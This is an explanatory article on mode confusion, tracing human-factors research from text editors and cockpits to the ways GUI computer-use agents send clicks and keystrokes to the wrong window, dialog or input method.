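# Mode confusion in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces

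## What is a mode error, and how does an AI agent send input to a screen?

A mode error is an action that suits the state a person believes a system is in, but not the state it is in. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, gave an example from an experimental text editor with separate modes for entering text and giving commands. When a writer tried to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while in command mode, the editor treated the letters as commands, which destroyed the entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

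AI agents that operate ordinary software can also make mode errors. A graphical user interface (GUI) agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates programs through their windows, buttons and menus. It observes the screen and sends clicks and keystrokes. The effect of each click or keystroke depends on which window is in front, whether a dialog box is open and what the last click selected. An agent that is wrong about any of these can rename, send or delete something unrelated to its task.

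A mode is a state of a system that determines what a given input does. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode an operator believes the system is in and its actual mode, and mode errors are the actions that result. Much of the research on mode confusion comes from aviation. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) describe flight crews who are wrong about which mode they are in and so make inappropriate requests of the automation. They also apply the term to crews who poorly understand what the automation does in certain modes. This second problem is better described as a lack of mode awareness. Mode awareness means knowing the system's current mode, what the system does in that mode and what will change it.

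Everyday devices can make it hard to keep track of the current mode. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. A viewer sets it to operate the video recorder and starts a film, then gets a phone call and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because "mute" works only after the viewer presses "TV". The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so the viewer can know the mode only by remembering which mode button was pressed last.

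Degani had a worse experience with a car's cruise control. He set it at 40 miles per hour on a rainy night, overrode it with the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. On the exit ramp he let the car slow down. When it dropped just below 40, the cruise control cut in, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection. The switches looked the same whether the system was dormant or about to take over, so even a perfect knowledge of cruise controls would not have helped him.

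### Mode errors among other slips

Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, to develop a theory of how people carry out actions. He used "slip" to mean an action the person did not intend, so a poor decision carried out as intended is not a slip.

Norman sorted slips by the stage at which they arise. Some arise when a strong habit displaces a weaker plan. For example, a driver who means to go to the fish store, along nearly the same route as the drive home, arrives home without fish. Others come from an action triggered at the wrong moment, as when a runner who was counting steps answered a "Good morning" with "Thirty-three". Mode errors arise when a person forms the intention, and Norman describes them as "erroneous classification of the situation". In one of his cases, a person picked up a ringing office telephone and shouted "Come in", which would have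 been a sound response to a knock on the door. On Norman's analysis, the intention, the specification of the act and its execution are all in order in such cases, and only the reading of the situation is wrong. Knowing the editor's mode, rather than typing more carefully, would have saved the manuscript.

Norman's categories of error can overlap. He classifies turning the starter of a car whose engine is already running as a repeated step, but notes that it could also count as a mode error. Most of the mode errors he collected happened on computers. People typed one editor's end-of-text symbol into systems that did not need it, or tried to delete a file with the command that deletes a line.

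### Modes on a "modeless" desktop

One way to prevent mode errors is to remove modes, and Tesler (1981) argued for doing this in *The Smalltalk Environment*. He had begun designing office software at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in 1973, where he watched secretaries learn the text editors of the time. They asked how to get out of a mode at least as often as how to do something. Experts had trouble too. In many systems, typing D could replace the selected character with a D, insert a D before it, or delete it, depending on the mode. Modes also kept users from reaching the rest of the machine. A writer who had forgotten a file's name when the editor asked for it had to leave the editor to look at a list of files.

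Tesler's solution was to have the user select text before choosing a command, so the system never has to wait in a special state for the user to specify what the command applies to. Typing always replaces the selection, and inserting text means replacing an empty gap. He was willing to keep shift lock because at worst it turns a "d" into a "D", never into a Delete command. He also conceded that overlapping windows, which his colleague Alan Kay had devised, are "modes in sheep's clothing". He thought them friendlier than other modes because users could not enter one unknowingly and could leave it by pressing a button.

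Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, replied that almost everything people do involves modes, including work on the supposedly modeless Apple Macintosh. They argued that an open dialog box is a mode, and so is the state in which the pointer has changed from an arrow to an I-beam. Selection, on which Tesler's method rests, also creates modes. In the Finder, the Macintosh's file manager, typing usually had little effect when nothing was selected, but it could rename a selected file. Sellen and colleagues called such accidental renaming a common mode error. They suggested that when people call an interface modeless, they often mean that it shows enough context to reduce mode errors and makes its modes easy to enter and leave. They did not expect modes to disappear, because programs keep gaining functions while the number of basic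 actions a user can perform stays about the same.

Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "mode". Tesler's *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* (2012) repeats his original definition, in which a mode lasts for a time, belongs to no particular object and does nothing except affect how the user's input is interpreted. Having a file selected is not a mode in this sense, because that state belongs to an object. The interface designer Jef Raskin defined an interface as modal for a given gesture if the gesture can produce different responses depending on the current state, and the user's attention is not on that state. His definition is reproduced in *Modes*, a page of course notes from DePaul University. By that definition, the selected file counts as a mode for anyone who is thinking about something else. The broad sense used by Sellen and colleagues is the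 most useful for studying misplaced input, since the file loses its name under any definition. Tesler had softened somewhat by 2012. He accepted that modes can be good in graphics programs when they support a metaphor like picking up a brush and the screen shows the current mode where the user is almost certain to look.

The most restrictive mode on a modern desktop is the modal dialog, a window that blocks input to the rest of an application until the user closes it. Tesler recalls that the typical dialog on Apple's Lisa computer worked this way in the early 1980s. Other modes are easier to miss. Caps Lock changes the case of letters, and the keyboard layout determines which letter a key produces, so the key that types Q on an American layout types A on a French one. Input methods, the programs people use to type Chinese or Japanese on an ordinary keyboard, can hold typed letters until the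 user confirms which characters to convert them to.

### Where clicks and keystrokes go

The operating system delivers clicks and keystrokes by different rules. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *Mouse Input Overview*, a mouse event normally goes to the topmost window under the pointer's hot spot, the single pixel that counts as the pointer's position, even if the user was working in another window. A program can also capture the mouse, typically to follow a drag, and then receive mouse events even after the pointer has left its window.

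Keystrokes have no position on the screen. They go to the window and element that have keyboard focus. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview* describes focus as a temporary property of a window, which receives all keyboard input until the focus changes. Users move the focus by clicking or pressing Alt+Tab, but a program can also give it to one of its own windows, which weakens Tesler's assurance that nobody slips into a window unknowingly. Windows uses the selected keyboard layout and the state of Shift and Caps Lock to turn a keystroke into a character. It also attaches flags to keystroke messages to record whether a dialog box or a menu is active.

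The same principle applies inside a web page. A bug report passed on by Kacmarcik (2015) quotes the draft standard for browser events, under which a key event goes to the focused element, or to the body of the page if no element has focus.

In practice, the two rules are linked because a click usually moves the focus as well. When the user clicks an inactive window, Windows normally activates it and then delivers the click. The window's program can instead accept the click without activating the window, so a button responds while keystrokes still go elsewhere, or activate the window and discard the click. According to Microsoft's overview, mouse wheel input goes to the window with the keyboard focus, wherever the pointer is, though newer versions of Windows can scroll the window under the pointer instead.

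### The agent's loop

The model in a GUI agent has no direct connection to the computer it operates. Between them is the tool layer, software that captures the screen for the model and turns the model's chosen actions into input events. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current documentation for developers who want its Claude models to control a desktop, sets out a cycle that runs as follows:

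1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, and declares the actions available.
2. The model asks for a screenshot. The tool layer captures the screen, shrinks the image if necessary and returns it.
3. The model chooses an action and writes it as a short structured message, for example `left_click` with the coordinates 512 and 742, counted in pixels of the screenshot.
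4. The tool layer converts the coordinates to those of the real display and generates the mouse or keyboard event, which the operating system then routes by its usual rules.
5. The tool layer returns a result. The model asks for another action or a new screenshot, or ends the task with an answer in text.

Some agents use an accessibility tree instead of an image of the screen, or alongside one. The tree is a structured list of interface elements that an operating system or browser provides to assistive software, such as the screen readers that blind people use. It typically gives each element's role and name, and often its state. Anthropic's desktop tool relies on images. For tasks that stay within web pages, the company recommends a separate browser tool, whose actions read and operate the page itself.

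The desktop tool has 17 actions. The table groups them by what the model has to specify and what then determines the recipient.

| Actions | What the model specifies | What determines where the input goes |
|---|---|---|
| `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click`, `double_click`, `triple_click` | A point, or nothing for the current pointer position; optional modifier keys | Whatever lies under the pointer when the event arrives |
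| `left_click_drag` | A start point and an end point | Whatever lies under the start point, then the rules of the drag |
| `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up` | Nothing | The current pointer position, or a program that has captured the mouse |
| `scroll` | Direction and amount; optional point | The pointer position or the focus, depending on the system |
| `type` | The text | The current keyboard focus |
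| `key`, `hold_key` | A key or combination, with a repeat count or duration | The current keyboard focus, except for combinations the system reserves |
| `mouse_move` | A point | Whatever lies under the pointer, which may react to hovering |
| `screenshot`, `zoom`, `cursor_position`, `wait` | At most a screen region or a duration | These send no input |

A click goes to a location on the screen, but the keyboard actions don't specify which element receives the input. Although `cursor_position` reports where the pointer is, no action in the set reports which element has keyboard focus. The model has to infer this from signs in the image, such as a text cursor or a highlighted title bar.

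Suppose an agent has to enter the name "Dana Reed" in a form. It sends `left_click` with the position of the name field, then `type` with the text "Dana Reed". For the name to end up in the field, the click must have hit the field, and the field must have gained focus and kept it until the last letter. The `type` message doesn't specify any of these conditions. Anthropic's example, a click followed by the text "pictures of cats", has the same structure. According to the documentation, the text goes into whatever the click focused.

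When one of the conditions fails, the letters go somewhere other than intended. If a dialog has opened after the click, they go to the dialog. If the click landed on an empty part of a web page and no element has focus, they go to the body of the page. In a web application with single-letter shortcuts, each letter may then trigger a command, much as in Norman's editor. If a file manager like the one Sellen and colleagues described still has focus and a file is selected, the letters may rename that file "Dana Reed". These are all examples of misdirected input, which is a click or keystroke that reaches a window, element or mode other than the intended one.

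The tool layer may return the same result in every case. Anthropic tells developers that a short text such as "OK" is enough for most actions that do not return an image. "OK" correctly confirms that the tool layer sent the keystrokes, but only a new observation can show where they went. Claude may also request the click and the typing in a single response, so it cannot look at the screen between them. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if its actions had succeeded, without explicitly checking their results.

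## What did research on people find about causes and prevention?

People often act without checking which mode a system is in, and early experiments tested whether a clearer signal would help. In 1986 Monk published an experiment in which each keystroke made a sound that depended on the current mode. According to Sellen and colleagues, the sounds reduced mode errors by a third. Monk argued that sound suits this purpose because people do not constantly watch the display while they work.

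A sound that follows a keystroke comes too late to prevent it. Sellen and colleagues suggested a continuous tone instead, with a different timbre for each mode, so that users could hear the mode before they acted. They described mode signals along five dimensions. The table shows where Monk's sound and the two signals that Sellen and colleagues tested fall on each dimension.

| Dimension | Monk's keystroke sound | Coloured screen | Foot pedal held down |
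|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Hearing | Sight | Muscle tension |
| Available before the user acts? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lasts as long as the mode? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to ignore? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who maintains it? | The system | The system | The user |

They expected a signal to work better if it lasted, was hard to ignore and required the user to keep it up.

### The foot pedal experiments

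Sellen and colleagues tested this with 12 experts and 12 novices in a simplified version of vi, a Unix text editor with a reputation for mode errors. The keys h, j, k and l move the cursor in vi's navigation mode but type letters in insert mode. Participants worked through a text of about 190 words and inserted "errorerror" after each of the 75 words in capitals. Every three to six seconds, another computer beeped and showed a digit, and the participant had to click the matching button with a mouse. When they returned to the editor, they had to work out which mode they had left it in.

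Each participant did the task in four conditions. In two of them, the "i" key started insert mode and Escape ended it. In the other two, participants held down a piano's sustain pedal to type and released it to navigate. With each method, the screen turned dark pink during insert mode in one condition and stayed white in the other.

The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors. The switching method explained 15.6% of the variance in the number of errors, and the screen colour explained 4.8%. If unnecessary presses of Escape are not counted as errors, the figures are 11.0% and 4.1%. Sellen and colleagues warned against reading too much into the comparison, because the size of each effect depends on the versions the experimenter chooses. A flashing screen, for example, might have reduced errors more. But the pink screen was much more conspicuous than the small changes of cursor shape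 that most programs rely on.

The pedal also helped people return to the editor faster after an interruption, while the screen colour made no significant difference. The researchers treated the delay in returning partly as time spent working out the mode. They suggested that the colour competed for attention with a task that was already visual, and that people can choose not to look at it.

Experts made more mode errors than novices on average, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sellen and colleagues suspected that experts could be careless because they knew how to recover. The pink screen helped novices even when they had the pedal, but did not help experts who had it. Novices often looked at the screen deliberately to check the mode after an interruption, while experts may have looked at it more, but not necessarily to check the mode.

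The first experiment did not show whether the pedal worked because people held it down or just because they used a foot. Sellen and colleagues therefore tested 15 more experts with the keyboard, the original pedal and a latching pedal, all without the coloured screen. With the latching pedal, one press started insert mode and another ended it, so the foot was free in between.

People made fewer mode errors with a pedal they held down than with a latching pedal or the keyboard. The latching pedal did better than the keyboard if unnecessary presses of Escape were counted as errors, but otherwise there was no significant difference. Experts often press Escape in vi to make sure they are in navigation mode, since an unnecessary press causes at most a beep. They can't take the same precaution with a latching pedal, because an extra press switches the mode.

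Sellen and colleagues concluded that modes the user maintains are safer than modes the system maintains. By this reasoning, holding down Shift should cause fewer mode errors than switching on Caps Lock. They recommended user-maintained modes for short, frequent interruptions of a main task, where fatigue is not a problem. They acknowledged that using a pedal to maintain a mode would be impractical on an aeroplane, and that some programs need more than two modes.

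*Providing a Structured Method for Integrating Non-Speech Audio into Human-Computer Interfaces* (Brewster, 1994) presents a way to find information that an interface hides from its users, including its current mode, and to choose sounds that reveal it. Brewster tested scrollbars, buttons and windows with added sounds. The sounds improved performance, shortened recovery from errors and reduced workload, and users did not find the interfaces more annoying.

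### Automation that changes mode by itself

In the text editor vi, the mode changes only when the user changes it, but an aircraft's automation can also change mode by itself, either when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or to keep the pilot from putting it into an unsafe state. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the older idea of mode error does not cover the problems this creates. Pilots have to anticipate the next mode as well as know the current one. They can also go wrong by doing nothing after a change they did not notice.

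Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a trainer for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft's flight management system, which can follow a programmed route, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers designed the flight around situations that their earlier surveys and observations had shown to cause trouble, and questioned the pilots during quiet moments and after the flight.

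Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the system that controls engine thrust pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots described pulling the throttles back without disconnecting the system. One of the four who gave the right procedure thought it was just standard practice and did not know why it mattered.

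Only five pilots correctly predicted the two main mode indications during takeoff. On the final descent, the researchers cut the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot at least once to activate a mode that would bring the aircraft to it.

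The researchers chose these situations because they were difficult, so the numbers do not measure how often pilots lose track of modes on ordinary flights. But they show that pilots who manage well on routine flights can have serious gaps in their understanding. After the flight, some said they had never realised they did not know these things.

In the 1990 crash at Bangalore, an ordinary input had an effect the pilot apparently did not expect. According to Sarter and Woods, he selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously entered. In that phase of flight, this also switched the automation to "open descent", a mode in which the engines went to idle and the automation ignored any programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

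The 1992 crash near Strasbourg shows that a display can be ambiguous in the same way as a control. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes how the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The display read "3.3", but in the active mode this meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended far too steeply in darkness and bad weather, and 87 people died.

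The accident that drew the most attention to mode confusion happened in April 1994, when an Airbus A300 crew lost control while approaching Nagoya, Japan. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that US regulators named conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also describes a much less serious incident in which a first officer cleaned the autopilot's control panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched it from holding altitude to climbing. The crew noticed only when an altitude alarm sounded.

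Cockpits display the current mode, but pilots miss many of the changes. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots miss 30 to 40% of changes to the mode display, even though a green box briefly highlights each one. He does not describe how they measured this. In a 1995 simulator experiment he also cites, researchers changed the vertical mode without any command from the pilot. The display showed each change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

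Pilots may miss changes because they look in the wrong places or because they do not know when to expect a change. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, described a study designed to separate these explanations. Researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tracked the eye movements of 20 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They altered the mode display at several points to see whether the pilots noticed, and afterwards tested how well the pilots understood the automation.

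In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded that flight crews usually discover their mistake from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. They found the risk greatest when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

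The simplest remedy Sarter and Woods proposed was fewer and simpler modes. Rosenkrans reports that a typical airliner had about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and altitude, while an experimental Boeing design needed only seven. Sarter and Woods also suggested displays that show the automation's past behaviour and predict what it will do next.

They were more cautious about "forcing functions", which stop a user from continuing until a problem is corrected. A forcing function works if a given intention has only one right action, or if the machine can infer what the user wants. Otherwise it has to question almost every action, and may interrupt at the worst possible time.

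### Finding mode confusion in a design

A designer can find some confusing modes by drawing a diagram of a system's states. Andre and Degani did this for the cruise control that had surprised Degani on the exit ramp. They identified five states, shown here in simplified form:

```
 1 OFF --switch on--> 2 ON --set speed--> 5 ACTIVE <--resume-- 3 STANDBY

|   ^                  ^
                                  gas pedal |   | speed falls      |

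v   | to set speed     |

4 OVERRIDDEN             |

brake from 4 or 5 -------+

 Switching off leads from every state back to 1.
```

In state 2, the cruise control is on but has no set speed. Setting a speed leads to state 5, where the cruise control controls the car. Pressing the gas pedal leads to state 4, where the driver goes faster than the set speed and the cruise control waits. Braking leads to state 3, where the cruise control stores the speed but does nothing until the driver presses "resume".

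If the driver lifts a foot off the gas pedal, the car keeps slowing down in state 2, but in state 4 it slows only to the set speed, and then the cruise control takes over. This takeover is the only change in the diagram that happens without a new action by the driver. States 2 and 4 are the two that Degani's switches did not distinguish.

Andre and Degani's standard is that users should be able to keep track of the system from its display, without remembering what they did earlier. To apply it, a designer looks for two states that look the same but respond differently to the same event. A light that came on whenever the cruise control was engaged would meet the standard, because it would be off in state 2 and on in state 4.

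A display that shows all the necessary information may still not help a user who misunderstands the machine. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore compare the machine's behaviour with a description of what the user expects. In a small example, the machine has four modes but the user knows of only three. If the user enters a, a, a, a, the machine produces x, y, z, x, as expected. If the user enters a, b, a, a, the user again expects x, y, z, x, but the machine produces x, y, z, z. The machine's mode stops matching the user's belief at the second input, but the user can't see a difference until the fourth.

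Their formal definition treats the machine's behaviour as a process P and the user's expectations as a process S. Both describe events as the user perceives them and include only what matters for safety. There is no mode confusion if:

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the process may refuse to perform next. The first condition means the machine never does anything the user considers impossible, and the second means it never refuses to do something the user considers certain.

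These conditions allow the user's model to be less detailed than the machine. A caller may know that a phone will produce either a ringing or a busy tone without knowing which, and neither will surprise them. Other automated checking methods required the two models to be equivalent, which Bredereke and Lankenau considered stricter than necessary. But they accepted that a user who has to keep several possibilities in mind may lose track of them.

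Researchers also used the definition to identify four causes of mode confusion. Users can misunderstand the machine, or leave out something important when they simplify what they know. They can also miss an event, or understand everything correctly and then forget which mode they are in. Better training could help with a misunderstanding, but a signal is more useful for an event the user cannot perceive.

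Bredereke and Lankenau tested their method on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its driver and steers around obstacles. They found one problem while writing the descriptions. The back of the wheelchair swings outwards in a curve, so the wheelchair may brake for an obstacle behind the driver's head. The driver sees no reason for the braking and believes the wheelchair is still under manual control. Bredereke and Lankenau proposed adding a light that shows when the wheelchair is avoiding an obstacle.

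A program that compares such descriptions automatically found two more. In one, the user wrongly believed that the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped. This matters because getting around a nearby obstacle may require turning the wheels fully before moving off. The other arose because people feel the joystick move before they feel the wheelchair respond, so they can give a second command before noticing the effect of the first.

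After the researchers had dealt with these problems, the program proved that the two descriptions contained no others. One of the comparisons involved about 100,000 states. But the user was Lankenau, an expert who wrote down his own expectations. The researchers resolved the problem with the wheels by correcting his belief. The proof holds only for his model as long as it stays the same, and a novice might have quite different beliefs.

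*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding risks that arise from interactions between people, software and organisations. Analysts use it to examine each controller's model of the process, identify what could make that model inaccurate and write requirements to prevent this. Bishop and colleagues demonstrated it on the Boeing 777's autopilot, looking for inappropriate feedback as well as mode confusion.

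### When an error does not show confusion

Researchers often infer mode confusion from what people do, but the same behaviour can have other causes. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) gives the example of a driver who answers a text message while using a system that assists with driving but requires constant attention. The driver may be confused about the mode and believe that the car is driving itself, or may know that it is not and have decided that the message is more important.

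Correct behaviour is equally ambiguous, because people with a wrong idea of the current mode can do the right thing by luck or because the interface leads them to it. In Sarter and Woods's study, the pilot who would have disconnected the automatic thrust control because he thought it was standard procedure gave the right answer without understanding the mode. Three other pilots could explain afterwards how the system worked, but had failed to use this knowledge when they needed it. The experts who pressed Escape unnecessarily in vi are harder to classify, because they may have been wrong about the mode, or they may have been unsure of it and pressed Escape as an easy precaution.

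Plum and Shi knew of no standard test for awareness of driving modes. They propose combining several measures, such as driving behaviour, eye movements and questionnaires, chosen to rule out other explanations like distraction, workload or too much trust in the system. They did not test such a combination themselves. They also recommend distinguishing a person's general knowledge of the available modes from their knowledge of which one is active, since a person can have the first without the second.

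Each measure of awareness has weaknesses. Sarter and Woods distrusted people's ratings of their own awareness, because people who have misjudged a situation may not realise it. Researchers can also stop a simulation and ask the pilot what is happening, but the question itself can remind the pilot of something they had overlooked. Sarter and Woods preferred to plan events during the flight that an attentive pilot should respond to, and to ask afterwards why the pilot did or did not respond.

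## How does an agent's input end up in the wrong place?

An agent's mistakes can be as hard to interpret as a pilot's. If an agent clicks and the wrong window responds, the cause may be a wrong belief about the screen, poor aim or a poor plan. The misplaced click is a mode error only if the agent was wrong about the state of the computer.

### A working definition

Let f(x, u) be the effect of an input u when the computer is in state x. The state includes anything that can change what the input does, such as the keyboard focus, the order of overlapping windows, an open dialog or the active input method. An agent believes that the state is x′, and chooses u because it wants the effect f(x′, u). If the actual state is x, the agent makes a mode error when

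f(x, u) ≠ f(x′, u)

and the difference matters for the task or for anything else the user cares about.

In the earlier form example, u is the keystrokes for "Dana Reed". The name field has focus in x′, so f(x′, u) is a completed field. If a file manager has focus in x and a file is selected, f(x, u) is a renamed file.

Mode confusion is the mismatch itself, x ≠ x′, and it can be harmless. In vi, for example, it may only lead to an unnecessary press of Escape. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition compares everything a machine can do with everything its user expects. The definition here applies to one input at one moment, so it suits step-by-step records of an agent's actions.

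*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks that mostly involve several Windows programs, describes an agent's work in similar terms. In its model, a function takes the current state and an action and gives the next state. The agent receives only a partial observation of the state, such as a screenshot.

Identifying x′ is harder because an agent may not keep a single record of what it believes. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined faults in open-source GUI agents. They define an agent's state as everything it works from, including its observations, memory, earlier actions and reasoning. None of these necessarily includes information about keyboard focus. Published cases often describe only the agent's action, so the reader has to infer x′ as a state in which that action would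 have made sense.

### Errors that look similar

Grounding errors and mode errors can both cause misdirected input. In a grounding error, the agent chooses the right target but gives the wrong screen position for it. A failed click is a grounding error rather than a mode error if it would have worked had it landed where the agent meant it to.

*A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a platform for testing agents on Android phones, gives an example from the shopping app Wish. The agent had to open the Categories tab, but it clicked the wrong coordinates, landed in the shopping cart and got stuck there.

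Some grounding errors start with how the developer handles the screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, the most common cause of poor click accuracy is sending screenshots at the display's native resolution when it exceeds the model's limits. Shao and colleagues found a smaller fault in UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source desktop agent, where one component would round a coordinate of 512.5 to 513 and another would round it to 512.

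An agent can also know the state but be wrong about f, what an input does. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create a folder and pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which shows or hides the browser's bookmarks bar. A closer look at the screen would not have corrected the agent's idea of the shortcut.

If the plan is bad, the input does what the agent expects but not what the task requires. In another of Choi and colleagues' examples, the agent clicked the thumbnail of the third page when it should have been working on the second.

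Choi and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures in records of the agents' work. They counted a failure as a grounding error only if the agent's written reasoning named the correct target. Their other categories do not separate mode errors from other failures. A false belief that a dialog is open counts as misunderstanding the visible screen. A false belief that an action succeeded counts as a "cognitive failure", as does following the wrong step of a plan.

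A grounding error can also lead to a mode error. In a task from the same study, the agent had to play an online video in the VLC media player. It opened the right dialog, missed the Play button and wrongly assumed that it had finished the task. This grounding error left the agent with a false belief about the player. If it had then pressed the space bar to pause the video, that would have been a mode error.

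### How the agent comes to believe the wrong state

An agent has two main sources for its belief about the current state: its latest observation, o, and its history of earlier actions and results, h. The belief can go wrong in four ways:

1. The observation o contains the necessary evidence, but the agent misreads it.
2. The same o is compatible with two states in which the input has different effects. Andre and Degani looked for this flaw in displays, and careful reading cannot overcome it.
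3. The history h contains an action that failed or never took place, but the agent assumes its result.
4. The observation o was accurate when the tool layer captured it, but the state changed before the input arrived.

These causes can combine. An agent may be most likely to rely on its history when the screen does not clearly show whether an action worked.

### Misreading the screen

Choi and colleagues list several ways agents misread a visible state. An agent may mistake a closed drop-down list for an open one, misidentify the selected object, or conclude that a filter has taken effect when it hasn't.

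In one spreadsheet example, an agent had to enter a formula in a column called "Total Earned". It misread a cell and put the formula in the "Total Hours" column. The column heading would have shown that this was the wrong column, and so would the address of the selected cell, which spreadsheets normally display above the grid.

It is unclear from their description how the agent came to use that cell. If the cell was already selected and the agent mistook it for one in the other column, typing the formula was a mode error in the broad sense that Sellen and colleagues used. If the agent clicked the cell because it had misread the heading, it chose the wrong target, and the formula went into the cell it had clicked. Neither explanation involves inaccurate clicking.

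*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses business software, reports two cases with a weaker link to misdirected input. In one, an agent using a program for managing customer relations could have finished after its fifth step, but it misread the page, carried on and gave a wrong answer. The paper does not report that any of the extra input had an effect the agent did not expect.

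The other case comes from iTOP, a program for managing IT services. The agent mistook one type of interface element for another, and its actions no longer suited the state of the page. Mo and colleagues do not say what the mistaken input did, but the same key can have different effects in different elements. Typing "d" in a text box enters the letter, while in many drop-down lists it selects an entry that begins with D. The element's role in the accessibility tree would normally show its type.

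### What the observation leaves out

A screenshot can show a button without showing which window would receive a click on it. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, a user asked UI-TARS-desktop to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent minimised its main window but kept a small, transparent status window on top of the desktop. It typed the greeting and clicked the send button, but the status window lay over the button and received the click, so WhatsApp never sent the message.

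The agent acted as if nothing covered the button. The click had the right coordinates for what the agent saw, so better aim would not have helped. The tool layer could have queried the operating system for the top window at those coordinates. A new screenshot after the click should have shown the greeting still unsent in the text field.

Shao and colleagues say the agent didn't check which window "holds focus". But the agent had just typed into WhatsApp, so WhatsApp probably still had the keyboard focus, and that check would have passed. Keyboard focus doesn't determine where a click goes. Later in the paper, they describe the missing information more precisely as the "topmost click owner".

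Keystrokes can go wrong even in the right window if the agent does not know which input method is active. Li and colleagues tested agents that typed with PyAutoGUI, a Python library that simulates key presses. The agents acted as if each key would enter its own character, but a Chinese input method captured some of the keystrokes and treated them as pinyin, the spelling of Chinese words in Latin letters. The input triggered system shortcuts, which led to errors in opening files, and corrupted some of the text. In one task, to write a Python program that reads data files, some words of the code came out in Chinese.

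Li and colleagues attribute the problem to characters outside the basic Latin set, which they say the input method often intercepts. This does not fully explain the Python program, because Python's keywords use ordinary Latin letters, which are what a pinyin input method collects. Li and colleagues also do not say which keystrokes turned into which shortcuts.

The screen may have shown signs of the active input method. Windows normally shows an indicator in the taskbar, and a pinyin input method usually opens a list of possible characters as the user types. An agent that overlooked these signs misread the screen, but one that sent all its text in a single action could not have seen the list until it finished typing. In either case, reading back the first few words would have revealed the problem.

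The clearest example of a missing observation involves a program called desktop-agent. After failing to use the Run dialog, a small Windows box for starting programs, it pressed Escape to close the dialog. Another part of the same software treated Escape as the user's signal to stop the agent. Because that part could not distinguish the agent's key press from the user's, it ended the run.

The agent acted as if Escape would only close the dialog, which is what Escape does in most programs. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists a similar problem among the design flaws that can lead to mode confusion, where automation behaves the same way in all but one or a few modes. Here the exception was in the agent's own software, and a picture of the dialog would not have revealed it. The agent needed to know that the listener was running, or the tool layer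 needed to mark the key press as its own. Shao and colleagues do not say whether the dialog also received the key press.

An accessibility tree can provide some information that a screenshot lacks, but it also has gaps. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) examines a common format that flattens the tree into a list of elements. If a modal dialog is open, the list contains both its buttons and those of the blocked window behind it, without explicitly distinguishing them. An agent may then try to use a background button at the correct position, but the dialog will block the input. Labeling which elements belong to the dialog would prevent this mistake.

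A screenshot would usually make the dialog obvious. But in the same study, agents that relied on screenshots often failed because they gave imprecise coordinates. Agents using the list could aim more easily, but they had more trouble telling which buttons worked.

An agent that lacks information sometimes stops instead of sending input to the wrong place. In Shao and colleagues' study, the web agent SeeAct needed a table column that it could reach only by scrolling sideways. It repeatedly concluded that nothing on the page matched its target, and stopped.

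A tool layer can provide some of the missing state directly. The one in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) can report to the model which window took focus after an action. This would help with misplaced typing, but it would not identify a transparent window that covers a button without taking focus.

### Assuming that an earlier action worked

Many inputs make sense only if an earlier one succeeded. One of the agents in WindowsWorld had to copy data from an Excel spreadsheet to a Word document. It copied the data, tried to switch to Word, and pasted as if Word were the active window. But the switch had failed, so the data went back into the source spreadsheet. Checking the active window's title or taking a new screenshot before pasting would have shown that Excel was still active.

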